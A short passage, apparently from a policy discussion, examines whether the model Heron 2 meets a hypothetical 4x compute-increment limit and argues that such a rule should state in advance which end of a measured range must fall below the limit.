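Heron 2 complies with a 4x limit on the combined increment, because even the top of the range is below 4x. If the rule instead limited the largest step in any domain, the result for code would not settle whether Heron 2 complies. Compliance would also be uncertain if the rule covered post-training as well, since the benchmark range runs from 3x to 8x and post-training compute rose twice as much as training compute. The rule should specify in advance which end of the range must be below the limit. Using the top gives a developer a reason to pay for more reference runs and test text, whereas using the bottom would reward a vague measurement.
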